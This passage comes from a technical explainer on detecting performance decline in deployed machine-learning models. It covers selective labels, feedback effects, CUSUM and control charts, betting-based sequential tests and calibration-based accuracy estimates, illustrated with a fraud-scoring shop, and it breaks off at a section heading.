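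**Accepting a few at random** is the most reliable way to narrow it. Suppose the shop lets through one in seven of the payments it would have blocked, which is 5 a day or 300 in sixty days. About 37% of them turn out to be honest in the bad period, compared with 27% before. Chance moves that share by only about 3 percentage points, so the change is clear. The shop also lets through about 190 frauds, which cost roughly €35,000 if they average €184. Letting through one payment a day would cut the cost to about €7,000, but chance would then move the share by 6 points, and the shop couldn't be confident that anything had changed.

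The shop can save money by letting small payments through more often than large ones, as long as it logs each payment's chance of being accepted and uses that chance to weight the results. But it learns nothing about payments that have no chance of being accepted. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the usual statistical corrections have the same limit because they assume that every case could have been selected.

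Ant International used a more drastic version before deploying new models. In one of its businesses, three competing models scored payments for eight weeks without intervening, so their decisions didn't prevent any outcomes from being observed. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest included 29.8% of the risky transactions, compared with 7.4% for the older model. This method gives a clean comparison before launch, but after launch a fraud model must block some payments to be of much use.

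**Comparing human reviewers** causes no extra fraud or defaults. Suppose a lender assigns applications to its loan officers at random. A strict officer accepts 70 of every 100 applicants, and 4 of them default. A lenient one accepts 90, and 8 default. The 20 extra applicants account for 4 defaults, which suggests that the strict officer turned away 16 people who would have repaid. This assumes that the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, and it can't show how many of the 10 applicants whom both would refuse would have repaid. The method also needs many cases per officer, and it doesn't work for a fully automatic system with one fixed threshold, because there are no differences between reviewers to compare.

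**Asking experts to relabel refused cases** works even where accepting cases at random would be unacceptable. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) considers a child welfare hotline, where outcomes are known only for the reports that staff choose to investigate. It uses experts' consistent judgments as a substitute label and combines them with observed outcomes. In simulations, this worked best in all cases except the method's own failure mode. The danger is that experts who share a prejudice also agree with each other, so the method would treat their biased judgments as correct.

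Experts are expensive, and their standards can change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends two checks for automated judges that screen the output of clinical systems, and both also suit human reviewers. The operator should have the judge rescore a fixed set of old cases to see whether its standards have changed. Clinicians should also review fresh cases, including some that the judge rejected.

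A lender can also use a model to predict the missing outcomes, which is known as reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues could test this because their data, unusually, included loans approved at random. They found that it had only modest potential to improve a credit model. A related method helped more with evaluation. It repeatedly draws plausible outcomes for refused applicants, based on prior knowledge of their risk, and averages the resulting performance scores. Using it to choose how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. It is much less convincing as a way to detect new failures, because if the risk of refused applicants has changed since the lender formed its prior beliefs, the predicted outcomes will still reflect the old risk.

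### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A label that arrives on time can still be misleading. Suppose a hospital's model raises 100 alerts for septic shock, and 40 of those patients would have developed it under ordinary care. Clinicians treat all 100, and the treatment prevents shock in half of those 40. The records then show 20 cases of shock and 80 apparent false alarms. The model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are right, was 40%, but the PPV calculated from the records is 20%. If the treatment improves, the calculated PPV will fall further.

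This can also hide a real decline. Suppose the model gets worse, so that only 20 of 100 alerts are right, and clinicians stop trusting it and no longer respond. All 20 correctly flagged patients now go into shock, and the measured PPV is still 20%.

The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, in 6,877 patients at five hospitals. Death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Nobody randomised the clinicians' responses, so some of this difference may have other causes.

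The statistician Jean Feng and co-workers have done much of the work on monitoring under such feedback. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, ask whether a hospital can simply monitor the patients who received no extra treatment, since their outcomes remain unaltered. An overall error rate for these patients is misleading, because they are mostly the ones whom the model considered safe. The authors instead compare patients with the same predicted risk, and show that this works under either of two conditions:

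- Treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have fared equally well without treatment.
- They would have fared differently, but by an amount that stays constant over time, so that it cancels out when the hospital compares one period with another.

Neither condition is easy to verify. The second fails if clinicians begin to rely more on something outside the log, perhaps because they suspect the model has got worse. In the worst simulated case, this shift coincided with the model's decline, and the monitor's chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%. Trust in the model can also delay detection. When clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and the decline mainly affected high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of the affected patients went untreated.

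The group also replayed the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019 and the alarm came in late 2020, although the chart suggests that the shift started in May. Possible causes include the hospital's changed use of anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic's effect on who had surgery. The method assumes that outcomes are known immediately, and a longer delay in learning them would have made the alarm even later.

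Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts hospital readmission and prompts follow-up appointments. They compared six monitoring procedures with a naive one that didn't correct for the model's effect on the observed outcomes. The naive procedure was the fastest to raise an alarm when the model got worse for all patients, but partly because the follow-up appointments had already lowered the measured positive predictive value before the model got worse. In other settings it was among the slowest. The best of the other six checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup of patients.

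Assigning the follow-up at random sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with a follow-up appointment, because random assignment gave more patients an appointment. It slowed detection when the change affected outcomes without one. The subgroup check worked about equally well without randomising, so a hospital would probably do better to start with that check.

A different approach is to estimate how many bad outcomes the model has prevented and add them back. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive the correction

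true PPV = observed PPV − CE / P(alert)

where P(alert) is the share of patients with an alert and CE is the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model causes. Suppose the 100 alerts above came from 1,000 patients, so P(alert) is 0.1. The model prevented 20 cases, so CE is −0.02, and the true PPV is 0.2 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.4, as it should be.

In their simulations, once the model had raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed PPV was off by about 65% and the observed sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes that the model catches) by about 40%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. However, the correction requires the hospital to know how well the treatment works, and the usual way to estimate that from records assumes that no hidden factor influenced who was treated. If the treatment becomes less effective and nobody updates the estimate,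 the correction will overstate how many bad outcomes the model prevented.

Hospitals could avoid these assumptions by randomly withholding alerts for some patients. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically problematic because, once clinicians rely on the alerts, withholding them may put patients at risk.

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that used to give radiotherapy to all its patients and now reserves it for those with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as predicted, and the model's AUC goes up.

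A hospital therefore can't judge a deployed model only by whether its AUC rises or falls. If a model predicts heart attacks and only high-risk patients are treated, a falling AUC means that the model helped if nobody was treated before, but that it did harm if everyone was. The proof covers a very simple case with one yes-or-no patient feature, but that is enough to show the problem. The log should also record what was done after each prediction, and the hospital should keep a record of how it treated such patients before it began using the model.

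### Overrides, complaints and appeals as labels

Even a label that seems objective depends on a definition. Dutta and colleagues ran one sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits, without showing its scores to clinicians, and compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. A hospital that switched definitions halfway through the year could see a sharp drop in AUC with no change in the model, so each label needs to include the version of the definition used.

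Where no outcome is available, operators often use people's reactions instead. A **human override** is easy to record, but it only shows that someone disagreed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool at Penda, a chain of clinics in Kenya, that gives clinicians a red, yellow or green response. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally high in quality, yet clinicians often didn't heed them. Counting each ignored alert as a model error would have made the tool look much worse than it was. Penda then began showing clinicians how often they left a case in red compared with their peers. After a change like that, overrides may fall just because staff feel watched, even if the model hasn't improved.

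Overrides also leave out errors that reviewers accepted and errors in cases that nobody reviewed. If the shop's staff check only payments with scores between 0.50 and 0.70, their overrides won't include a fraudulent payment that scored 0.31.

**Complaints** fill some of the selective-label gap, since a wrongly blocked customer has a reason to write in. If one in ten does, a rise in wrongful blocks from 8 to 13 a day would raise complaints over sixty days from about 48 to 78, which is more than chance would explain. But if wrongful blocks stayed at 8 a day and a new contact form raised the share who complain from 10% to 16%, complaints would rise by almost as much. Many blocked customers shop elsewhere instead of complaining, and some people can't complain because they don't speak the language or don't know that a model made the decision. People who benefit from an error, such as a thief whose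 payment goes through, hardly ever report it.

A **successful appeal** is stronger evidence, because someone has looked at the case again and reversed the decision. But it still depends on who appeals. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 20 appeal and 18 win. The 90% success rate applies only to people who had the time, the confidence and probably a good case. Even if every ruling was right, the number of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 18 to 998, because the other 980 applicants never appealed.

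## Testing whether the error rate has risen

Once the shop has matched labels to its decisions, it has an error count for each day of decisions and needs a rule for when a high count should raise an alarm. The detection delays below again exclude the 60-day label delay.

### Choosing the baseline

Naveed and colleagues place the choice of a baseline at the very start of monitoring. A bad choice can ruin any test that follows.

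Suppose the shop uses its latest 60 labelled days as the baseline, and the failure began halfway through them. The baseline error rate is then 4.5% instead of 4%, and the control chart described below takes an average of about 80 days to detect the failure instead of 22. If the failure covers all 60 days, the shop needs an outside standard, such as the model's results before launch or a fixed limit. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) can use either standard. It can raise an alarm when accuracy falls a set amount below its earlier level or below a fixed limit such as 80%.

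A moving baseline, such as "the previous 30 days", needs no maintenance, but 30 days after a sudden rise to 5%, the baseline is also 5% and the test no longer detects the failure. The test may never detect a slow rise. If the error rate climbs from 4% to 5% over twenty months, each day's expected count is only about 0.13 errors above the average of the previous 30 days.

A fixed baseline is safer. The shop should record the dates the baseline covers and replace it only deliberately, for example after checking a new model version.

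The baseline also has to be long enough. One week has 3,500 decisions, and the error rate measured in that week could easily be 3.7% by chance. A control chart based on that figure would raise a false alarm about every 140 days instead of every 450. Over sixty days, the measured rate is typically within about 0.1 percentage points of the true one. In one of their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas used a baseline of 1,000 cases and had to allow about 2.5 percentage points for its uncertainty, which is more than twice the rise the shop is looking for.

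### Why repeated ordinary tests mislead

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. For the shop, this means an alarm on any day with 28 or more errors. That is reasonable for a single test, but the shop tests every day. The probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on a language model that grades another model's answers. Li reran a test at the 5% level on a window of recent grades each time a new grade arrived, which Li describes as common practice. This raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. In a set of 60 "detections", 16 came before the change.

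The standard remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the tests. With 30 daily tests, each gets 0.17%, and the alarm threshold rises from 28 errors to 35. A rise to a 5% error rate then takes 33 days to detect on average, longer than the month the shop allowed. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two ways of dividing the chance of a false alarm over an endless series of tests. Both were less sensitive than the continuous-monitoring methods described later in this section.

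An operator also has to choose whether to limit false alarms by the average time between them or by the probability of ever having one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that these goals are incompatible. If the average time to a false alarm is finite, one is certain to occur eventually. Early false alarms can also be likely even when the average is long. A control chart with an average of 450 days has a 56% chance of a false alarm in its first year.

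The shop can accept that, because a false alarm takes up perhaps a morning of an analyst's time. A hospital that would have to switch off a model after an alarm might prefer to limit the probability of ever having a false one. According to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), limiting that probability often slows detection.

### The daily control chart

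Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when a day's error count exceeds

n p₀ + 3 √(n p₀ (1 − p₀))

where n is the number of decisions that day and p₀ is the baseline error rate. The first term is the expected number of errors, and the square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. For the shop, the expected number is 20, the standard deviation is about 4.4, and the limit is 33.1, so the alarm comes at 34 errors. On a day with 1,000 payments, it comes at 59.

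If the error rate is still 4%, chance alone produces 34 or more errors in a day about once every 450 days. If the rate has risen to 5%, the expected count is 25, and a day with 34 or more errors still occurs only about once every 22 days. The failure therefore takes about 22 days to detect on average, and more than 30 days about a quarter of the time.

The chart is slow because it tests each day separately. A run of 27, 24, 29 and 26 errors is suspicious, but none of these counts reaches 34, and the chart does not combine them. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that a detector that discards earlier evidence can miss a change.

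### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S and updates it after each labelled decision:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

The weight wₜ is a log-likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the result would be at the higher error rate with how probable it would be at the baseline rate:

- for an error, w = ln(0.05/0.04) = 0.2231
- for a correct decision, w = ln(0.95/0.96) = −0.0105

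An average day at the old error rate lowers the total by 0.56, unless the total is already at zero. An average day at the new rate raises it by 0.60. The shop raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, for example 5.7. Dividing 5.7 by 0.60 suggests a wait of just over nine days. The actual average is about eight, because chance moves the total both up and down, but it can't fall below zero.

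More importantly, the floor stops a run of good days from delaying detection of a later failure. Without it, 100 good days would bring the total down to −56, and it would take about 93 days of failure to get back to zero.

The table shows the average number of days until an alarm, with the CUSUM starting from zero:

| Error rate from the first day | Control chart, alarm at 34 | CUSUM, threshold 5.7 |
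|---|---|---|
| 4% (so the alarm is false) | 450 | 560 |
| 4.5% | 80 | 27 |
| 5% | 22 | 8 |
| 6% | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |

CUSUM detects the rise to 5% almost three times as fast as checking each day's count separately, and it raises fewer false alarms. On a single day, the failure adds 5 errors, while chance typically moves the count by 4.4. Over eight days, the failure adds 40 errors, but chance typically moves the total by only about 12 because random highs and lows partly cancel out. A large jump can be detected from one day's count, so adding up several days helps little.

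Raising the CUSUM threshold to 6.7 reduces false alarms to about one every 1,550 days and delays detection of the rise to 5% by less than two days. To make false alarms that rare with the control chart, the shop would have to raise the chart's limit to 36 errors, and detection would take about 51 days.

For the shop, the label delay still matters more than the choice of test. The failure causes 300 extra errors before its first label arrives, then about 40 more before the CUSUM alarm or 110 more before the control chart alarm.

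The control chart is better at catching faults that last only a day. A single day with 34 errors sets off the chart but raises the CUSUM total by only 2.7. The shop can run both, but it will then get a false alarm roughly every 250 days.

### DDM and ADWIN

CUSUM requires a known baseline and a guess at the size of the rise. Researchers who work on data streams wanted detectors that needed neither. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004 for models that keep learning from new examples. After i examples, it calculates the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation:

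sᵢ = √(pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / i)

The method stores the error rate and its standard deviation, p_min and s_min, from the point where their sum pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It gives a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2 s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3 s_min. It then retrains the model on the examples seen since the warning. The baseline is the best performance so far, which makes sense for a model that should improve as it sees more examples.

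The paper tested DDM with three learning methods on eight artificial datasets. On one in which the correct answers suddenly reversed, DDM cut a neural network's final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%. It made little difference on most datasets for the perceptron, the simplest of the three methods. The paper also used Australian electricity prices from 1996 to 1998. A decision tree trained with DDM got 10.4% of the last day's price movements wrong, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. These results show that discarding old data helped, but they give little information about detection delay or false alarms, because nobody knew when, or even whether, the electricity market had really changed.

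DDM also gets slower as the good period gets longer, because pᵢ averages over everything since the start. If the recorded minimum is close to 4%, DDM would take about 22 days to detect the shop's failure if it followed 100 good days, and about 38 days if it followed a year of them.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids this by letting the data determine how much history to keep. It compares the older and newer parts of its window at many possible dividing points, and drops the older part if the two differ by more than chance would explain. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) proves limits on both false alarms and missed changes. The drawback for an operator is that the failing period becomes the new baseline after the alarm, so there may not be another alarm if nobody acts on the first.

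Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) observe that current drift detectors rarely miss a change but still raise many false alarms.

### Tests that are valid at every moment

Newer methods guarantee a limit on false alarms however often someone looks. Many of them work like a series of bets. A bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most ε. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the bettor's wealth after t decisions as

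Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε))

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, and λ is the size of each bet, chosen before the result is known. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can expect to make money. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then limits the probability of ever multiplying the stake by 20 to at most 1 in 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, even if the shop checks after every payment for years.

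With ε = 0.04 and λ = 0.26, an error multiplies the wealth by 1.25 and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.99. The logarithms of these factors are the CUSUM weights. This test is therefore a CUSUM without the floor at zero, so wealth lost before a failure delays the alarm. If the failure starts on the first day of monitoring, the alarm comes about five days later. If it starts after 100 good days of betting at the same rate, little wealth is left and the alarm takes about 98 days from the start of the failure. Practical versions reduce this loss by adjusting the bets to past results.

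Podkopaev and Ramdas use a related approach based on confidence bounds. They calculate an upper bound U for the baseline error rate and, after each new label, a lower bound Lₜ for the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm comes when

Lₜ > U + tolerance

The tolerance is the largest rise the operator is willing to ignore. The bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit. The method assumes that cases are independent and that the penalty for each mistake (the loss) has a maximum. It does not assume that the new data come from one stable distribution, and it can use labels that arrive late or in batches.

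They tested it on images of handwritten digits that had been blurred, shifted or overlaid with zigzags, and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Only the shifted digits consistently raised an alarm, although a person would find them the easiest to read. The method correctly ignored changes that looked dramatic but added few errors. However, a 10-point rise is very large by the shop's standards, and the experiments don't show how quickly the method would detect a one-point rise.

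Averaging over the whole monitoring period also delays the alarm. After 100 good days, the shop's failure would have to last another 100 days before the average reached 4.5%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured such delays on a language model answering exam-style questions, with one labelled answer per time step. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the original method raised its alarm at about step 530. The paper's own version, which also used 15 answers per step with labels predicted by another model, raised its alarm at about step 500. The paper's default settings allowed a generous 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have meant a longer wait.

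The test of Timans and colleagues applies to the current error rate, so earlier good results can't hide a failure by lowering the average. They can still reduce the bettor's wealth, which delays the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard solution: start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does. This guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, but no longer limits the probability of ever having one.

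### Conformal martingales

Conformal test martingales use the same kind of betting, but the bet is that new cases differ from old ones. Each labelled case gets a strangeness score, such as the difference between the predicted and actual values. The p-value for a new case is the share of all cases, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If errors grow, small p-values become more common, and betting on them increases the bettor's wealth.

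The method doesn't require a known error rate, but it responds to any change in the scores, harmful or not. Podkopaev and Ramdas found other problems in simulations. When the failure was present from the start, the martingales missed it because there were no better earlier cases to compare it with. Even after 100 good cases, they often missed a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. If a failure continues long enough, it can also become part of the baseline, and the evidence of a change then shrinks.

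*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses the alarms about harmless changes by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs. If the shop's customers become younger, the method compares new payments mainly with old payments by young customers. A second martingale, which tracks only the inputs, triggers the reweighting in the main one and later helps to identify the cause of an alarm. An alarm from the main martingale means that the link between inputs and outcomes has changed, or the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to work.

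The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the weights are correct, and in practice another model has to estimate them. The guarantee also requires a condition called bag sufficiency, which means that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Earlier versions of the paper left this condition out, and the authors corrected the theorem after finding a counterexample. The correction doesn't affect the experiments, because the condition holds automatically in the setting the paper tested.

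In one experiment with medical spending data, the inputs changed in a way that didn't harm the predictions. The standard martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. Further experiments changed the link between inputs and outcomes in three datasets and measured how many labelled cases each method needed to raise an alarm, averaged over 200 runs. Each method had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

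| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Test by Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconducting materials | 173 | 803 |

The martingale detected the change at least three times as fast as the other test. Some of that lead probably arose because the martingale used the size of each prediction error, while the other test used only whether the true value fell inside a predicted range. The lead was much smaller when both methods were set to average 20,000 cases between false alarms. The martingale then needed 102, 156 and 143 cases to detect the change, and the other test needed 111, 154 and 193.

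WATCH had a separate set of good cases to compare against, so these results don't necessarily contradict the poor performance that Podkopaev and Ramdas reported. A martingale needs enough good history for comparison, but too much can reduce its wealth. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that a standard martingale's detection delay can grow in proportion to the length of the good period. They fixed this by starting a new bet at every moment and combining the results, which has a similar effect to CUSUM's floor. In their simulations, this method detected late changes up to about 350 times faster.

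The shop's choice of test depends on whether it counts a change in the inputs as a failure. If holiday shopping brings in more foreign payments and pushes the error rate to 5%, CUSUM raises an alarm, but the weighted martingale is designed not to. The shop needs that alarm if it wants to limit its losses, but the alarm would mislead it if it wants to know whether to retrain the model.

### Comparing the methods

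| Method | Speed | Main assumptions | What the operator sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart | 22 days for the shop | Known baseline, independent errors | Alarm limit |
| CUSUM | 8 days for the shop | Known baseline, independent errors | Size of rise to look for, threshold |
| DDM | Slower after a long good period | Independent errors, a good early period | Warning and drift levels |
| ADWIN | Depends on the size of the change and the length of the window | Independent errors | Confidence level |
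| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Slow for small rises after a long good period | Independent cases, limited loss | Tolerance, chance of a false alarm |
| Prinster and colleagues | 116 to 190 cases in their strict test | Correct weights, bag sufficiency | Strangeness score, weighting model, threshold |

Solozobov cites a benchmark with more than 2,700 experimental configurations in which no single detector performed best across all types and speeds of drift. In Li's experiments, a carefully tuned Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected a real change in the grading model only 8% of the time. A betting test detected the change in all 60 runs.

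The shop has a yes-or-no error, a stable baseline and plenty of labels, so CUSUM alongside a control chart is a sensible choice. A betting test is more attractive when the measure has an unfamiliar distribution or a false alarm would do serious harm. In either case, the shop should first test the monitor on its own records. It can take a period from the log when the model worked well, mark a random 1% of the correct decisions as wrong, and count the days until the alarm.

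### Seasons and clusters

The calculations so far assume that the error rate is the same every day. Suppose it is 3.2% on weekdays and 6% at weekends, which still averages 4%. A weekend day then has 30 errors on average, and about one in four weekend days reaches the alarm limit of 34. The shop would get a false alarm roughly every two weeks. It can prevent this by using separate baselines for weekdays and weekends, or by testing whole weeks. For yearly patterns, it needs at least a year of labelled history, and one year gives it only one previous December to compare with.

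The shop can also adjust the expected count to each day's mix of payments. At error rates of 3% for domestic payments and 13% for foreign ones, a day with 400 domestic and 100 foreign payments should have 12 + 13 = 25 errors. This adjustment prevents alarms about the holiday season but hides the extra losses, so the shop should also keep an unadjusted count.

Errors also tend to come in clusters. A thief who gets one payment through will try the same card again. Suppose payments come in groups of four, and the model gets either all four right or all four wrong. The average is still 20 errors a day, but the standard deviation doubles to 8.8, and the control chart raises a false alarm about every 16 days instead of every 450. CUSUM has the same problem, because it treats the four errors as independent.

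The simplest remedy is to measure how much the daily count varied during the baseline and use that figure instead of the formula's estimate. In this example, the alarm threshold would rise from 34 errors to 47. The shop could also count each card only once a day, which keeps the test more sensitive.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee also requires independent cases, so clusters undermine it too. The test by Timans and colleagues allows cases to depend on earlier ones, but it checks whether the expected error rate, given everything observed so far, ever exceeds the limit. A short burst of fraud can push that rate over the limit even if the long-run average is still 4%.

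### Testing calibration as well

A model's scores can become wrong while its error rate stays the same. Suppose the shop approves 470 payments a day, and its scores fall into two groups:

| Fraud score | Payments a day | Frauds expected from the scores | Frauds after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 70 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.0125 | 400 | 5 | 9 |

There are 12 approved frauds a day before and after the change, so none of the tests on the error rate will detect it. But if staff use the scores to choose which payments to check by hand, they will now check the wrong ones.

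A common measure for this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. It has a fixed maximum, so the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas can monitor it. They also show that the Brier score combines calibration error, how well the predictions separate risky cases from safe ones, and how uncertain the outcomes are to begin with. A rise in the score therefore doesn't prove that calibration has got worse.

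The Brier score can also be insensitive. In the example, it rises by only about 6%, which could plausibly be chance even over sixty days. Comparing expected and actual frauds within each score group is much more sensitive. Over the same sixty days, the scores predict 300 frauds in the low-risk group and the shop finds 540, while chance would typically change the count by only 17.

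## Looking for failure before outcomes are known

Even the fastest test of the error rate can't warn the shop until the first labels from the bad period arrive, after 60 days. Proxy signals need no labels, so they could give a warning within days. But each of them measures something other than errors, and can stop being correlated with them just when the model starts to fail.

### Signals available on the day

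Solozobov sorts proxy signals into seven categories. Two of them rely on partial information about outcomes, such as early labels scaled up with a maturation curve or fraud alerts from the card networks. The other five come from the log:

| Proxy signal | What the shop would watch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Share of payments in each range of fraud scores | Frauds with ordinary scores |
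| Input features | Amounts, countries, account ages | Changes in what the same inputs imply |
| Confidence | Average probability, according to the scores, that a decision is right | Errors the scores don't predict |
| Disagreement between models | Share of payments on which a second model decides differently | Errors that both models make |
| Review rates | Share of payments that staff check or overturn | Errors in payments that nobody reviews |

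The share of blocked payments is the easiest to watch. It can reveal a failure that outcome labels never show, such as the earlier example where the model became too strict and blocked 35 payments a day instead of 30. A CUSUM on the number of blocks, with the same threshold of 5.7, would raise an alarm after about 11 days. But five more fraud attempts a day would raise the same alarm if the model correctly blocked them all. Someone would have to investigate the payments to find out which had happened.

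Disagreement between two models can prove that errors exist, because when they give different yes-or-no answers about a payment, one of them must be wrong. If the shop runs an older model alongside the current one and they disagree on 60 payments in a day, they have made at least 60 errors between them. One of them has therefore made at least 30, though the count doesn't show which. Low disagreement doesn't prove that the models are accurate, because models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes.

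Review rates are slower. Solozobov estimates that they change days or weeks after the model does, and a new policy or a staff shortage can have the same effect. Their advantage is that a reviewer may know something that isn't in the log, so an override can carry real information about the outcome. (AI agents also produce behavioural signals, such as repeated attempts at the same step.)

### The population stability index

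Banks commonly summarise a change in the score distribution with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the scores into bins and compares each bin's share of decisions in the baseline, bᵢ, with its share in a new period, aᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no bin can cancel out another. Identical distributions give 0. Here is a shift in the shop's scores:

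| Fraud score | Baseline share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 80% | 70% | −0.10 × ln(0.70/0.80) = 0.0134 |
| 0.05 to 0.60 | 14% | 21% | 0.07 × ln(0.21/0.14) = 0.0284 |
| 0.60 or above | 6% | 9% | 0.03 × ln(0.09/0.06) = 0.0122 |

The PSI totals about 0.054. A common rule treats a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, so this one doesn't count, even though the shop now blocks 50% more payments than before. If the two upper shares had doubled, to 28% and 12%, the PSI would still be only 0.196.

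The 0.2 threshold comes from practice in financial services. Solozobov describes it as a heuristic with no theoretical grounding and no known error rates. It also ignores the number of decisions. With three bins and a day of 500 payments, chance alone produces an index of about 0.004 on average, so 0.054 is far too large to be luck. With ten bins and a slice of only 50 payments, chance alone produces an average close to 0.2. The same threshold would miss large changes in the shop's daily traffic and raise frequent false alarms in its small slices. A better method is to calculate the index for each day of the baseline and choose a threshold that good days rarely exceed.

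The index also depends on the choice of bins. With the three bins above, the scores of blocked payments could fall almost to the threshold and the index would stay at 0, because every score would still be in the top bin.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

PSI measures how far the scores have moved, but not how many more errors to expect. Calibrated scores, however, also predict the number of errors.

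Let qᵢ be the probability that decision i is right, given its inputs. For an approved payment with fraud score s, q is 1 − s, and for a blocked one it is s. Now count each right decision as 1 and each wrong one as 0. As *Estimating Multi-label Accuracy using Labelset Distributions* (2022) shows, the expected value of that count for a single decision is the probability that it is right, which is the model's confidence. Expected values can be added, so over N decisions

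expected accuracy = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N

This holds even when errors come in clusters, because expected values add whether or not the cases are independent. The table applies it to five payments. The last column shows the result if thieves then find a method that makes every approved payment ten percentage points more likely to be fraud without changing any of the inputs.

| Fraud score | Decision | Chance of being right, from the score | Actual chance after the change |
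|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Approve | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | Approve | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | Approve | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.31 | Approve | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | Block | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Average** | | **0.884** | **0.804** |

Before the change, the estimate of 88.4% is right, and the shop gets it without waiting for labels. After the change, the true figure is 80.4%, but the estimate is still 88.4% because the inputs and scores haven't changed.

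The method is much more useful when only the mix of inputs changes. On a normal day, the shop has 400 payments with a score of 0.0125, 70 with a score of 0.10, and 30 blocked payments with an average score of 0.73. The expected number of errors is 5 + 7 + 8 = 20 out of 500 payments, which matches the 4% baseline. After the shift in the PSI example, the same calculation gives about 27 errors, or 5.4%. The shop would learn on the same day that its error rate had probably risen by a third, even though the PSI was far below 0.2.

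These estimates depend on calibration. According to *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), a neural network's raw probabilities are often unsuitable, so the operator should first correct them using labelled data. The paper also argues that existing methods of this kind struggle when one outcome is rare, as in many medical images, and its own method calibrates each class separately. In the shop example, if the 400 payments with a score of 0.0125 actually have a 2% chance of being fraud, the estimate is too low by 3 errors a day, which is more than half of the rise the shop is trying to detect.

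The shop can only check calibration on payments that are at least 60 days old, and concept drift may have occurred since then. Solozobov notes that after such drift, the estimates typically overstate performance. NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool, uses this method and has the same problem. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (2024) describes a variant that is also affected, which estimates accuracy as the share of cases whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Prior shift can also break calibration, as in the earlier flu example.

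### D3M: testing for disagreement

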